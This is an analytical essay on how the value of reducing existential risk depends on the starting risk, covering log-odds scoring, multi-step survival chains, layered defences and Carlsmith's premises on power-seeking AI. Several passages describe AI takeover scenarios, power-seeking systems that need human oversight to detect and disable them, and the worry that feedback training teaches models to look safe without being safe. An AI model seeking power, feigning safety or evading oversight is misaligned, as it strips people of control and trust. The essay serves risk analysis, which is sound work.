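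When the risk is uncertain, the low estimates therefore carry more weight, increasingly so the further ahead we look. If humanity is still here in 10,000 years, the rate was probably low all along. The economist Martin Weitzman made the same point about the interest rates used to value distant costs and benefits. Economists still argue about why his result holds for interest rates, but averaging the chance of survival over the possible rates is ordinary probability.

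Shulman (*Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, 2022) applies Weitzman's point to the case for reducing existential risk. He thinks that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, its risk of extinction will probably approach zero. For instance, cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, and AI systems that states had built and inspected together could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He puts the chance of reaching such a stable state above 50%, and the risk in that state at around one in a million per century. He argues that someone would have to be far more than 99% sure that no stable state will ever come about to deny that the future is very long in expectation.

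The algebra supports him. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a risk of 20% per century will last forever, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will fall to one in a million per century after this one. Weighted by probability, halving this century's risk is worth 0.45v in the first case and 10,000v in the second. The two would be equal only if the chance of the risk falling were about 5 in a million. Almost anyone who is unsure which model is right should therefore calculate as if the single-step model were true, then multiply by the chance that it is. Halving a higher risk is then worth more, as in the single-step model.

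That conclusion requires the chance of safety to stay the same as the starting risk rises, but that chance may fall. Someone who thinks this century's risk is 20% probably has a low opinion of human institutions, and may doubt that they will ever make the world safe. If someone who puts the risk at 2% thinks the world has a 50% chance of becoming safe, and someone who puts it at 20% thinks that chance is only 5%, halving the risk is worth the same to both.

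A related error is to take the high risk from one set of possible worlds and the long future from another. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity faces a 39% risk in every century forever, and an even chance that it faces 1% this century and one in a million in each century after that. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 2,500v, and nearly all of that value comes from the second possibility, where there is little risk to remove. Someone who mistakenly combined the average risk this century, 20%, with a chance of roughly one half that the future is safe if humanity survives the century would get about 50,000v.

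*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, its author replied that the figure was "just my subjective judgement". The figure therefore has little support, even though the whole calculation depends on it.

The question was still open when Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether leading longtermists had answered Thorstad. (Longtermists hold, roughly, that the best things people can do today are those that benefit the far future.) One reply pointed to Shulman's comment. Another included a podcast transcript in which Thorstad describes his strategy as "shedding zeros". He says longtermists answer each objection by granting that it might reduce their estimate by several factors of ten and insisting that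 the estimate is still large enough. Their case can hold up after any one of these concessions, but he doubts that it can hold up after all of them. This is a fair complaint about the case for longtermism as a whole, but it has less force against the present argument, where a 10% chance of safety reduces the estimate by only one factor of ten.

Vasco Grilo, another commenter in the thread that Mathers began, raises the more practical problem that the easiest way to prevent extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026. He knows of no detailed model that shows how lowering near-term risk raises the chance of lasting safety. His concern applies to the factor (1 − r)<sup>N − 1</sup> in the time-of-perils formula, which is the chance that humanity survives the remaining danger. A project that delays a catastrophe by a year may be worth only about as much as one extra year, even if a long and safe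 future is possible.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that advanced technology might create an enormous amount of welfare in a short time, so the future could be immensely valuable even if humanity is doomed in the long run. This challenges the assumption that every century has the same value, v. If all the value comes at the end of this century, humanity only has to survive until then, and halving the risk is worth more the higher the risk is. If the value comes a century later, humanity must survive both centuries, and halving this century's risk is worth most when it starts at 50%.

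## How far does a given effort move the probability?

A given amount of work probably moves the probability of survival most when the outcome is uncertain, and least when humanity is almost certain to survive or to fail. This follows if effort multiplies the odds of survival, which is a common assumption with a reasonable argument behind it. Under a different assumption, the same work would move the probability 99 times as far at a starting risk of 99% as at 1%.

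The algebra so far gives the value of reducing risk but not the effort required. In the single-step model, a reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.01V at any starting risk, but a year of a researcher's time might reduce the risk by a tenth of a point at one starting risk and a thousandth of a point at another. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) uses the term "movability" for the number of percentage points that one unit of effort adds to the probability of the good outcome.

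### Four rules for effort

Suppose humanity passes the step if its safety work clears a bar of unknown height. A little more work makes a difference only if the bar is just above the level the work would have reached anyway, so its effect on the probability of passing depends on how likely the bar is to be there. Different beliefs about the bar's height therefore lead to different rules for how far a given effort moves the probability.

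Each unit of effort might remove a fixed fraction of the remaining failure probability. Suppose each new safety check catches half of the faults that the earlier ones missed. One check halves the risk, two cut it to a quarter, and no number of checks eliminates it.

Effort might instead multiply the survival probability. For someone with one guess at a combination lock, learning one digit makes opening it ten times as likely, whether the lock has three dials or ten. This rule must eventually fail, because the survival probability can't exceed 1.

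A given effort might instead multiply the odds of survival. Doubling those odds is almost the same as halving the risk when the risk is low, and almost the same as doubling the chance of survival when the risk is high.

Finally, each doubling of the total effort might add a fixed number of percentage points. Someone should expect this if they don't even know the rough scale of the problem, and think it is as likely to need between 1,000 and 2,000 person-years of work as between 100,000 and 200,000.

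The table shows how many percentage points each rule adds at five starting risks. The sizes (halving, doubling, five points) are only illustrations, so the useful comparisons are within each row.

| What the effort does | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the failure probability | 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 49.5 |
| Doubles the survival probability, up to 100% | 1 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
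| Doubles the survival odds | 0.5 | 4.7 | 16.7 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Adds five points (one doubling of total effort) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The same work moves the probability most for a pessimist under the fixed-fraction rule. Under the odds rule, it has the most effect for someone who starts near 50% and little effect for someone near 0% or 100%.

The row for doubling the survival probability looks symmetrical only because that probability cannot exceed 100%. At starting risks of 1% and 10%, doubling would take it past 100%, so the effort removes all the risk. A multiplier small enough to keep survival below 100% adds the most for the optimist, who starts with a higher survival probability.

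The doubling in the last row is not a fixed amount of work. Going from 500 researchers to 1,000 takes 500 more people, and the next doubling takes another 1,000. A post on how much a career in AI safety is worth assumed a 10% chance that alignment researchers would avert a disaster, in the scenarios where their work matters, and divided it by the number of researchers. Shulman replied that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have. One more person therefore adds less than the average person does, so he suggested spreading the probability of success over a number of doublings of the total effort.

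If the 10% is spread evenly over the ten doublings between one researcher and about 1,000, each doubling adds one percentage point. The average researcher would then have contributed 0.01 points, but the last 500 would have contributed only 0.002 each, a fifth of the average.

Shulman also tentatively suggested that the next doubling would reduce the risk by 5–10% of its current level, not by 5–10 percentage points. This is the fixed-fraction rule with effort measured in doublings. The next doubling would lower a starting risk of 50% by 2.5 to 5 percentage points, and a starting risk of 1% by 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points.

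*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares AI safety with other projects by person-years of effort, and judges it harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. It guesses that 10–20% of the work is done, in which case between two and three and a half more doublings of the total effort would finish it. But anyone who thinks the problem might be far harder than Apollo should spread the remaining probability over many more doublings, and expect less from each.

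If difficulty is spread evenly over doublings, each doubling adds a fixed amount to one person's estimate of the chance of survival, but that amount can differ between people. Suppose two funders both spread the difficulty this way, starting from the first doubling, and agree that researchers have already completed ten. One thinks the hardest plausible version of the problem takes 12 doublings. For her the risk is 2 in 12, or about 17%, and the next doubling adds 8.3 points. The other thinks it could take 20. For him the risk is 50%, and the next doubling adds only 5 points. His gain is smaller in proportion to his lower chance of survival.

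All four rules are also smoother than real research. Another participant in the careers discussion doubted that anyone could write down how talent turns into results, and pointed out that a hundred times as many good people might succeed where a formula built on doublings predicts almost no progress. But some alignment researchers think that each crucial insight has to build on the last, so hiring more people wouldn't speed up the work much. If they are right, doubling the budget would not double the effort that counts.

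### Why effort might multiply the odds

A LessWrong commenter gave the argument for the odds rule in two sentences in 2022. It makes the unknown bar more precise and takes four steps to spell out.

1. Humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds a bar, b. The quality is uncertain. It centres on an expected value, q, and varies around it according to a logistic distribution with spread s. (The logistic distribution is a bell-shaped curve, much like the normal distribution but with slightly fatter tails.)
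2. The probability that quality exceeds the bar is then 1/(1 + e<sup>−(q − b)/s</sup>).
3. The survival odds are therefore e<sup>(q − b)/s</sup>, and their logarithm is simply (q − b)/s.
4. Work that raises the expected quality by one unit raises the log-odds by 1/s, wherever the bar is.

Call that constant gain α, so that α = 1/s. (These are natural logarithms, in which doubling the odds adds about 0.69.) For a small effort, multiplying the odds translates into a gain in the survival probability of

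αp(1 − p).

The change in probability is 0.25α at a starting risk of 50%, 0.09α at 10% or 90%, and 0.0099α at 1% or 99%. A small project therefore reduces the risk about 25 times as much when it starts at 50% as when it starts at 1% or 99%.

Suppose the spread is 10 units of quality. An optimist thinks the expected quality is 22 units above the bar, which makes the risk 10%. A pessimist thinks it is 46 units below, which makes the risk 99%. If a research programme then raises the quality by 7 units, both should accept that it has roughly doubled humanity's odds of survival. The risk falls to about 5% for the optimist and about 98% for the pessimist.

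They agree only because they share the same spread. Suppose a second pessimist, also at 99%, thinks the bar is only 4.6 units above the expected quality, with a spread of 1. One extra unit of quality lowers his estimate of the risk by 1.7 percentage points, but lowers the first pessimist's by only 0.1. So even under the odds rule, the starting risk doesn't determine how far a given effort moves the probability, because a 99% risk can describe either a distant bar with a wide spread or a near bar with a narrow one.

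The logistic curve was also chosen for convenience. If uncertainty about quality followed a normal distribution, a small effort at 99% risk would achieve about 7% of what it achieves at 50%, compared with 4% for the logistic. With the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, it would achieve only 0.1%. A small effort achieves the most at 50% under all three distributions, so that part of the conclusion is fairly robust, but how much less it achieves at the extremes depends on the distribution.

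### Scoring work in log-odds

The threshold argument appeared in the comments on a 2022 post by Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the post, which was partly a joke, he said humanity would not solve alignment and proposed that people instead help it die with more dignity. He thought survival so unlikely that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". He therefore measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so that doubling a tiny chance would still add one bit of dignity.

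*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that the log-odds scale "stretches out" probabilities near zero and one, and recommends it when a small difference between two probabilities matters more than its size suggests. On this scale, going from 99% to 98% is about as big a step as going from 50% to 33%. In the single-step model, though, the fall from 50% to 33% is worth 17 times as much.

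People who disagreed with much of the post still liked scoring work in bits, mainly because optimists and pessimists might find it easier to agree that a piece of work was worth one bit than that it halved the risk.

Suppose two people are trying to open a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 gives them 3.32 bits of progress (the base-2 logarithm of 10). They can agree on this even if one thinks the lock has three dials, which would leave 6.64 bits, and the other thinks it has ten, which would leave about 29.9 bits.

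Strictly, the lock illustrates the rule that multiplies the probability of survival. Learning a digit makes a single guess ten times as likely to succeed. This is almost the same as multiplying the odds by ten while success is improbable, but not when few digits are left to learn. Learning the last digit raises the chance from 10% to 100%, which makes the odds infinite.

Another reply described survivors of a plane crash swimming west towards a shore that might be a few miles away or a thousand. They can agree on how far they have swum even if they disagree about whether they will live.

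The AI researcher Paul Christiano supposed that his own estimate of the risk was 20% and Yudkowsky's was 99%. He then imagined a major success: researchers found a practical way to make sense of the alien knowledge inside an AI model, and the method suggested how to attack other big problems. He thought that his own estimate might fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky, as Christiano imagined him |
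|---|---|---|
| Risk before and after | 20% to 10% | 99% to 98% |
| Survival odds before | 4 to 1 | 1 to 99 |
| Survival odds after | 9 to 1 | 1 to 49 |
| Progress in bits | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| Percentage points gained | 10 | 1 |
| Value | 0.10V | 0.01V |

Both men would agree that the breakthrough helped by about one bit, but they would still disagree tenfold about what it was worth. The comments distinguished how far a piece of work goes towards solving the problem from how likely humanity is to fail anyway. Log-odds measure the first. A funder choosing between this breakthrough and some other use of the money also needs the second, because the starting risk determines how many percentage points each bit is worth.

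Optimists and pessimists may also disagree about how many bits a given effort earns. The commenter who described the lock suggested the AI example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. Both sides might count this method as part of the solution, since nobody has to specify the model's goals by hand. But a pessimist may think that it teaches models to look safe instead of being safe, in which case it earns no bits and might even set humanity back. A lock doesn't raise that problem, because everyone can check whether a digit is right. The reader who had asked for the explanation had never seen anyone estimate the chance of success rigorously enough for calculations in log-odds to be useful.

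The coin-toss example in section two showed why maximising average log-odds would be a mistake. The defence in the comments was that log-odds are only a short-term target and the long-run aim is still the probability of survival. A gambler with many bets ahead should think in fractions of his bankroll. Likewise, someone near the bottom of the curve can make improvements that multiply, even though each looks worthless alone.

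If the risk starts at 99%, doubling the odds of survival once adds about one percentage point to the chance of survival. Six doublings raise that chance to 39%, and a seventh adds another 17 points. This is a reason to persist, and it means that a project is worth far more if six others of the same size will also succeed than if it stands alone.

But another commenter gave a good reply. Someone who expects those six improvements should already have a much higher estimate of survival, because the estimate should include expected progress. A pessimist who puts the risk at 99% and then justifies a project by the progress others will make is using two different starting risks. If the other improvements are likely, 99% was too high, and if they are unlikely, the project lowers the risk by about one percentage point.

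Yudkowsky seems to have worked harder when he thought his effort would achieve more. He wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, where the curve is steep, that he had partly burned himself out, and that he was now trying a little less hard. This is consistent with setting effort according to αp(1 − p), although a one-bit gain in log-odds counts the same anywhere on the curve.

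*Success without dignity*, a reply to his post, disputes his starting point and puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%, even if the AI safety field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. One reason is that alignment might turn out to be easy for roughly human-level AI systems, which could then help to control more advanced ones. On this view, humanity is in the zone "where marginal effort is most valuable". The odds rule partly supports this. At a 10% chance of survival, a small effort raises that chance about nine times as much as it would at 1%, but only about a third as much as it would at 50%.

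### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

A 50% estimate of the risk can mean that the outcome could easily go either way, or that it is almost settled and nobody knows which way. Forethought illustrates this with a bill before a city council. If the members are undecided, the bill might have an even chance of passing, and lobbying them could well change the result. If they will all follow a mayor who has already decided, but nobody else knows what he decided, the chance is again even, but lobbying is probably a waste of time.

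The paper defines civilisation's "objective" chance of survival as the fraction of worlds that survive among many imagined copies of the present one, with differences too small for anyone to notice. People don't know this fraction, so they have a probability distribution over it, and their ordinary estimate of the chance of survival is the average of that distribution. The paper applies the same idea to "flourishing", which means achieving a mostly great future, given survival.

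The model, which Carlo Leonardo Attubato devised, assumes that one unit of effort adds the same amount, α, to the log-odds whatever the objective chance is. Let p be the objective risk and p̄ its average. (Counting chances of success instead, as Forethought does, gives the same formulas.) If the risk were known, movability would be αp(1 − p). Since it is unknown, we take the average:

1. The expected movability is α times the average of p(1 − p), which is α times the average of p minus the average of p².
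2. The average of p² equals p̄² + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance, the usual measure of how widely p is spread around its average.
3. The expected movability is therefore α[p̄ − p̄² − Var(p)], or

α[p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)].

The variance can't be negative, so uncertainty about the objective risk never raises the expected movability and usually lowers it. It falls to zero if someone is sure that the outcome is settled but doesn't know which way. The next table shows several distributions with an average risk of 50%.

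| Belief about the objective risk | Variance | Expected movability |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 0 | 0.25α |
| Any value from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 0.083 | 0.167α |
| Even chance of 20% or 80% | 0.09 | 0.16α |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.125 | 0.125α |
| Even chance of 1% or 99% | 0.24 | 0.01α |

The Jeffreys prior is a U-shaped distribution that statisticians use for a probability they know almost nothing about. Forethought starts from it because someone who is radically uncertain should find odds of 10,000 to 1 not much less plausible than even odds, and a distribution that treats all percentages as equally likely makes such extreme odds very improbable. This prior only halves the expected movability compared with a risk known to be 50%. In the last row, where the objective risk is always far from 50%, a small project achieves one twenty-fifth of what it would if the risk were known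 to be 50%.

The loss from this uncertainty is smaller for a large programme. Suppose a major international effort doubled the odds of success seven times. If the objective risk were certainly 50%, the effort would add 49 percentage points to the probability of success. If the risk were equally likely to be 1% or 99%, it would add about one point in the easy world and 55 in the hard world. The average gain would be 28 points, still more than half as much.

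Forethought estimates that uncertainty about difficulty reduces the expected effect of a given effort on the probability of flourishing by about 60%. Its distribution puts most of the weight on flourishing being very unlikely, perhaps 10% on an objective probability between 0.1 and 0.95, and a small amount near 1. The reduction for survival is smaller, so accounting for this uncertainty makes work on survival look about twice as good relative to work on flourishing. Fin, who wrote the text, was struck by how small the reductions were and thought a factor of two was minor compared with all the other uncertainty.

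The smaller penalty for survival rests on evidence that doesn't transfer easily to AI. Extreme estimates of survival are less plausible because nuclear near misses suggest that survival was never guaranteed, and because technology might mostly stall at levels humanity already knows it can survive. But nuclear near misses are weak evidence about whether people can control an AI system more capable than themselves. The paper mentions both the possibility that AI takeover is easy to avert, like the millennium bug, and the possibility that building superintelligent AI would doom everyone. Someone who takes both possibilities seriously, and finds little in between plausible, should apply a larger penalty to AI risk than to survival in general.

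The formula also requires α to be independent of p, as Forethought makes clear. If effort shifts the log-odds more in some worlds than in others, the simple result no longer holds, and we have to average the product α(p)p(1 − p). Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, and effort adds ten times as much to the log-odds in the hard world because nobody has yet tried the most promising ideas there. If α is the gain in the easy world, the expected movability is about 0.054α, more than five times the figure in the table. Forethought also warns that later units of effort may have quite different effects from earlier ones.

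A constant α can be badly misleading, as an exam example shows. A student's preparation guarantees a mark of exactly 50, and the pass mark is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. Whether the student passes is already settled, so the objective chance is 0 or 1, and with any fixed α the formula gives an expected movability of zero. Yet one more mark would raise the chance of passing by five percentage points, since there is a 5% chance that the pass mark lies between 50 and 51. The formula gives zero because no finite change in the log-odds can turn certain failure into certain success, as a single mark does for a student just below the pass mark.

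So a settled outcome can still be worth working on if extra effort would change it, which depends on whether the unknown bar could be close. In the council example, lobbying is hopeless because the members will follow the mayor whatever anyone tells them, not just because he has already decided. AI risk might resemble the exam, if a little more research could meet a technical requirement, or the council, if the outcome depends on a few governments or companies that researchers can't influence.

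A similar point came up in a LessWrong debate that drew on physics. One participant, who works on AI safety, thought the outcome was probably overdetermined, so random quantum events over the next few years would be extremely unlikely to save a doomed world. When others asked why he worked on the problem, he answered that determinism is no reason to give up, because he was still uncertain which outcome was coming and his choices would help determine it.

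But his critics had a stronger argument than determinism. Random events affect how much work gets done, for example when someone falls ill or loses a month to an accident. If such events almost never change the outcome, then a month of extra work almost never changes it either. So anyone who believes that a year of their own work could matter must also believe that a similar amount of luck could matter, and that the outcome is therefore not quite settled. He agreed that his choices had meaning only in worlds where they could affect survival.

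Movability is different from tractability, though people often say "tractability" when they mean movability. Effective altruists use a framework that compares causes by multiplying their importance, tractability and neglectedness. In this framework, tractability is the percentage of the remaining problem solved by each 1% increase in total effort. Forethought points out that raising the chance of success from 98% to 99% and from 80% to 90% both solve half of the remaining problem. If both take the same proportional increase in effort, they are equally tractable, but the second adds ten times as many percentage points.

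With p as the risk and E as the total effort so far, the relationship is

movability = tractability × p/E.

Dividing by E means that one more unit of effort moves the probability further on a neglected problem, because it is a larger percentage increase when little work has been done. Multiplying by p turns a relative reduction in risk into an absolute one.

Anyone who applies a single tractability score for AI safety to every starting risk is assuming the fixed-fraction rule, under which pessimists gain most. Under the odds rule, tractability is α(1 − p)E, which falls as the risk p rises. With the same α and the same total effort E, tractability is 99 times lower at a starting risk of 99% than at 1%. The remaining problem is 99 times larger, so the two differences cancel, and a small effort lowers the risk by the same 0.0099α per unit of effort in both cases.

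## What if survival takes more than one step?

If humanity has to get through several dangerous steps, making one of them safer is worth more when the others are likely to go well. Strengthening one of several defences is worth more when the others are likely to fail, if a catastrophe happens only when all of them fail. Neither effect is visible in the single-hard-step model because it combines everything into one number, p.

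### When every step must go well

Suppose humanity must survive both AI and engineered pandemics. If it gets through AI with probability s<sub>1</sub> and through pandemics with probability s<sub>2</sub>, it survives both with probability s<sub>1</sub>s<sub>2</sub>. For a chain of n steps, the chance of survival is

S = s<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub> × … × s<sub>n</sub>.

The steps don't have to be independent, so long as each probability assumes that humanity has already passed the earlier ones.

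Multiplying any one of these probabilities by k multiplies S by k. This is the setting where harsimony's "10X" fits best. Cutting one step's risk from 99% to 90% makes the whole future ten times as valuable, however many other steps there are and however dangerous they may be. (Cutting it from 10% to 1% still makes the future only 1.1 times as valuable.)

The absolute gain depends on the other steps. Adding d to s<sub>1</sub> is worth d × s<sub>2</sub> × … × s<sub>n</sub> × V, where V is now the value at stake once humanity has passed every step. So a nine-point cut in AI risk is worth the same whether the risk starts at 10% or 99% only if the other steps are together as likely to go well in both cases. Suppose an optimist about AI gives the other steps a combined 90% chance of going well, and a pessimist about AI gives them 10%. The nine points are then worth 0.081V to the optimist and 0.009V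 to the pessimist.

The next table shows what happens when humanity faces two independent risks of the same size and someone eliminates them one at a time.

| | Two 90% risks | Two 10% risks |
|---|---|---|
| Survival at the start | 1% | 81% |
| After removing one risk | 10% | 90% |
| After removing both | 100% | 100% |
| Gain from the first removal | 9 points | 9 points |
| Gain from the second removal | 90 points | 10 points |

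Removing the first risk adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival in both columns, because with two risks of size r the gain is r(1 − r), which is the same for 90% as for 10%. Removing the second adds r. With two 90% risks, removing one raises the value of removing the other tenfold, from nine points to 90. A funder who expects someone else to deal with the pandemic risk should therefore value work on AI far more than a funder who expects nobody to. Credit is also hard to divide. If two teams each eliminate a 90% risk, each can truthfully claim that the chance of survival would be 90 points lower without its work, although together they added only 99.

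When some steps are more dangerous than others, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point helps most at the most dangerous step. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity would survive with probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the chance of surviving both from 1.6% to 3.6%, while doubling the 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2%.

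Most people don't find this intuitive. Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 participants to divide resources between risks. The participants responded sensibly to how much each risk would fall with investment, but they gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. They made the same mistake when the researchers reworded the problem to emphasise survival.

The mistake of treating each risk separately does little harm when every risk is small, as Toby Ord notes in an appendix to his book *The Precipice* (2020). If humanity faces one risk of 10% and another of 1%, a point off the larger risk is worth only 10% more than a point off the smaller, so the reductions nearly add up. For someone who puts AI risk at 99%, the difference is very large.

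Taking the other steps into account can also reverse a conclusion about where effort achieves most. Under the odds rule, a small effort adds αs(1 − s) to one step's survival probability, s, and so adds αS(1 − s) to humanity's overall survival probability, S. S is the same for every step, so if α is too, effort achieves most on the step with the highest risk.

Suppose the AI risk is 99% and the pandemic risk is 50%. If each risk is considered on its own, a unit of effort reduces the AI risk only one twenty-fifth as much as it reduces the pandemic risk. But work on pandemics helps only if humanity also survives AI, which has a 1% chance, while work on AI helps only if humanity also survives pandemics, which has a 50% chance. After accounting for this, effort on AI does about twice as much good as effort on pandemics. This compares two steps for one person. It doesn't mean that a pessimist has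 more to gain from AI work than an optimist, because the pessimist's S is lower.

### The same step many times

The steps might all be of the same kind. Suppose developers release a series of powerful AI systems, each with an independent 10% risk of catastrophe. The next table shows the effect of halving every system's risk.

| Number of systems | Survival at 10% risk each | Survival at 5% risk each | Gain in points |
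|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 25 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.2 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 0.6 |

With ten systems, the same improvement gains five times as many points as it does with one. The gain peaks at about 26 points with 13 systems. It shrinks with more systems because humanity is unlikely to survive so many trials, even at 5% risk per trial. If the trials never stop, this becomes the constant-risk model.

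In a long series of systems that each carry a small risk, halving the risk per system changes the overall survival probability from S to roughly the square root of S. A survival probability of 1% becomes about 10%, so the total risk falls from 99% to about 90%. Developers would have to cut the risk of every system more than tenfold to take the total from 10% to 1%. The two changes in harsimony's comparison are still worth the same, but here they require very different amounts of safety work.

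A technique that makes every system safer is much more valuable than extra care with one system. If developers halve the risk from one of ten systems, humanity's chance of survival rises from 34.9% to 36.8%. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment with choices of this kind. Participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing all their winnings and any chance to earn more. They could pay to halve the risk in the current round. Someone who never paid would have had at most an 8% chance of reaching the end.

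### When every defence must fail

So far, one failure anywhere has been enough for a catastrophe. But humanity may have several defences, any one of which could save it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
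- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. They also compare them to four coins tossed one after another. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed only if all four land tails.

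The risk is therefore the product of four failure probabilities, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier defences have failed. "Destroyed" here covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy within a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues work out the risk for five imaginary people, and the table shows how likely each person thinks each defence is to succeed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
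|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper says that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of their risks of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34.4%, which differ by a factor of 2.9. This is the same mistake that harsimony made. For someone who gives each defence between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, the paper puts the risk between about 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or 32%.

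Neither slip affects the main conclusion, which is that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment and oversight would together need more than a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases. That is a demanding standard, but the calculation assumes only four defences. A fifth with an even chance of working would halve everyone's estimate of the risk. The authors acknowledge that there may be other survival stories.

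Write the four failure probabilities as f<sub>1</sub> to f<sub>4</sub>. The starting risk is

p = f<sub>1</sub> × f<sub>2</sub> × f<sub>3</sub> × f<sub>4</sub>,

so halving any one of them halves p. For the alignment fan, cutting oversight's failure rate from 60% to 30% lowers the total risk from 21.6% to 10.8%. Cutting the technical plateau's failure rate from 90% to 45% has exactly the same effect. *Defense in depth*, an online reference entry, states the general rule: when the layers multiply, halving the risk at one of them reduces the total by the same degree, whatever the size of the change in percentage points.

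When defences are layered, it is natural to describe progress as a relative reduction in risk, but its value still depends on the starting risk. Halving one layer's failure rate is worth 0.33V to the pessimist, 0.03V to the moderate optimist and 0.00005V to the strong optimist.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, uses the same arithmetic to argue that it is usually best to invest significantly in each of three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive and rebuild. This makes sense if the first improvements to each layer are the cheapest, since a 10% cut in any layer's failure rate reduces extinction risk by the same amount. Prevention may deserve a larger share because it also stops disasters that would kill millions of people without threatening extinction.

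But the layers can interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be more willing to live peacefully with people who treat them as partners, and that trying to dominate them could provoke conflict. Oversight means watching AI systems and disabling the dangerous ones, so stricter oversight might make alignment less likely to work. Suppose the moderate optimist halves oversight's failure rate to 25%, but this raises alignment's failure rate from 50% to 75%. The total risk then falls to 4.7%, instead of the 3.1% it would reach if alignment were unaffected.

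### Steps that share a cause

Unlike the coins in the analogy, real defences may not be independent. A frantic race between companies could make a ban less likely, leave less time for alignment research and weaken oversight. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a critical forum post, criticises people who study existential risks for typically treating them as nearly independent. The same worry applies to treating the defences against a single risk that way.

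Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each of four defences fails 20% of the time in a careful world and 80% of the time in a careless one. Each defence still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is 20.6%, more than three times the moderate optimist's 6.25%.

Multiplying the probabilities still gives the right answer if each one takes the earlier failures into account, instead of staying at 50%. When the first defence fails, the world is probably careless, so the second is 68% likely to fail. If the second fails too, the third is 76% likely to fail, and if all three fail, the fourth is 79% likely to fail.

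A shared cause of failure makes layered defences less effective, but it makes a chain of dangerous steps easier to survive. In the earlier example, ten AI systems each carry a 10% risk. If they all come from one training method and share its flaws completely, then either all ten are safe or all ten are dangerous, and humanity survives with probability 90% instead of 35%. In an intermediate case, the method is equally likely to be good, with a 1% risk per system, or bad, with a 19% risk. If the systems' risks are otherwise independent, humanity survives with probability of about 51%.

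| How much the steps share a cause | Survival with ten systems at 10% risk each | Survival with four defences that each fail half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 35% | 94% |
| Partly | 51% | 79% |
| Completely | 90% | 50% |

In the bottom row, both structures behave like a single step. The gain from safety work also shrinks as the systems' outcomes become more correlated. Halving the risk of every system adds 25 percentage points to the chance of survival if the systems are independent, 15 in the intermediate case, and 5, the same as for one system, if they all succeed or fail together.

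People can also work on a shared cause directly. In the careful-or-careless example, lowering the chance of a careless world from 50% to 25% cuts the total risk from 20.6% to 10.4%, about as much as halving the failure rate of one defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such causes risk factors and give bad global governance as an example. It would not kill everyone by itself, but it weakens the defences against things that could.

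### Splitting the argument into premises

The best-known attempt to break AI risk into parts is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith lists six claims about the period up to 2070 and assigns each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
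|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
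| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He had always treated the numbers as rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.
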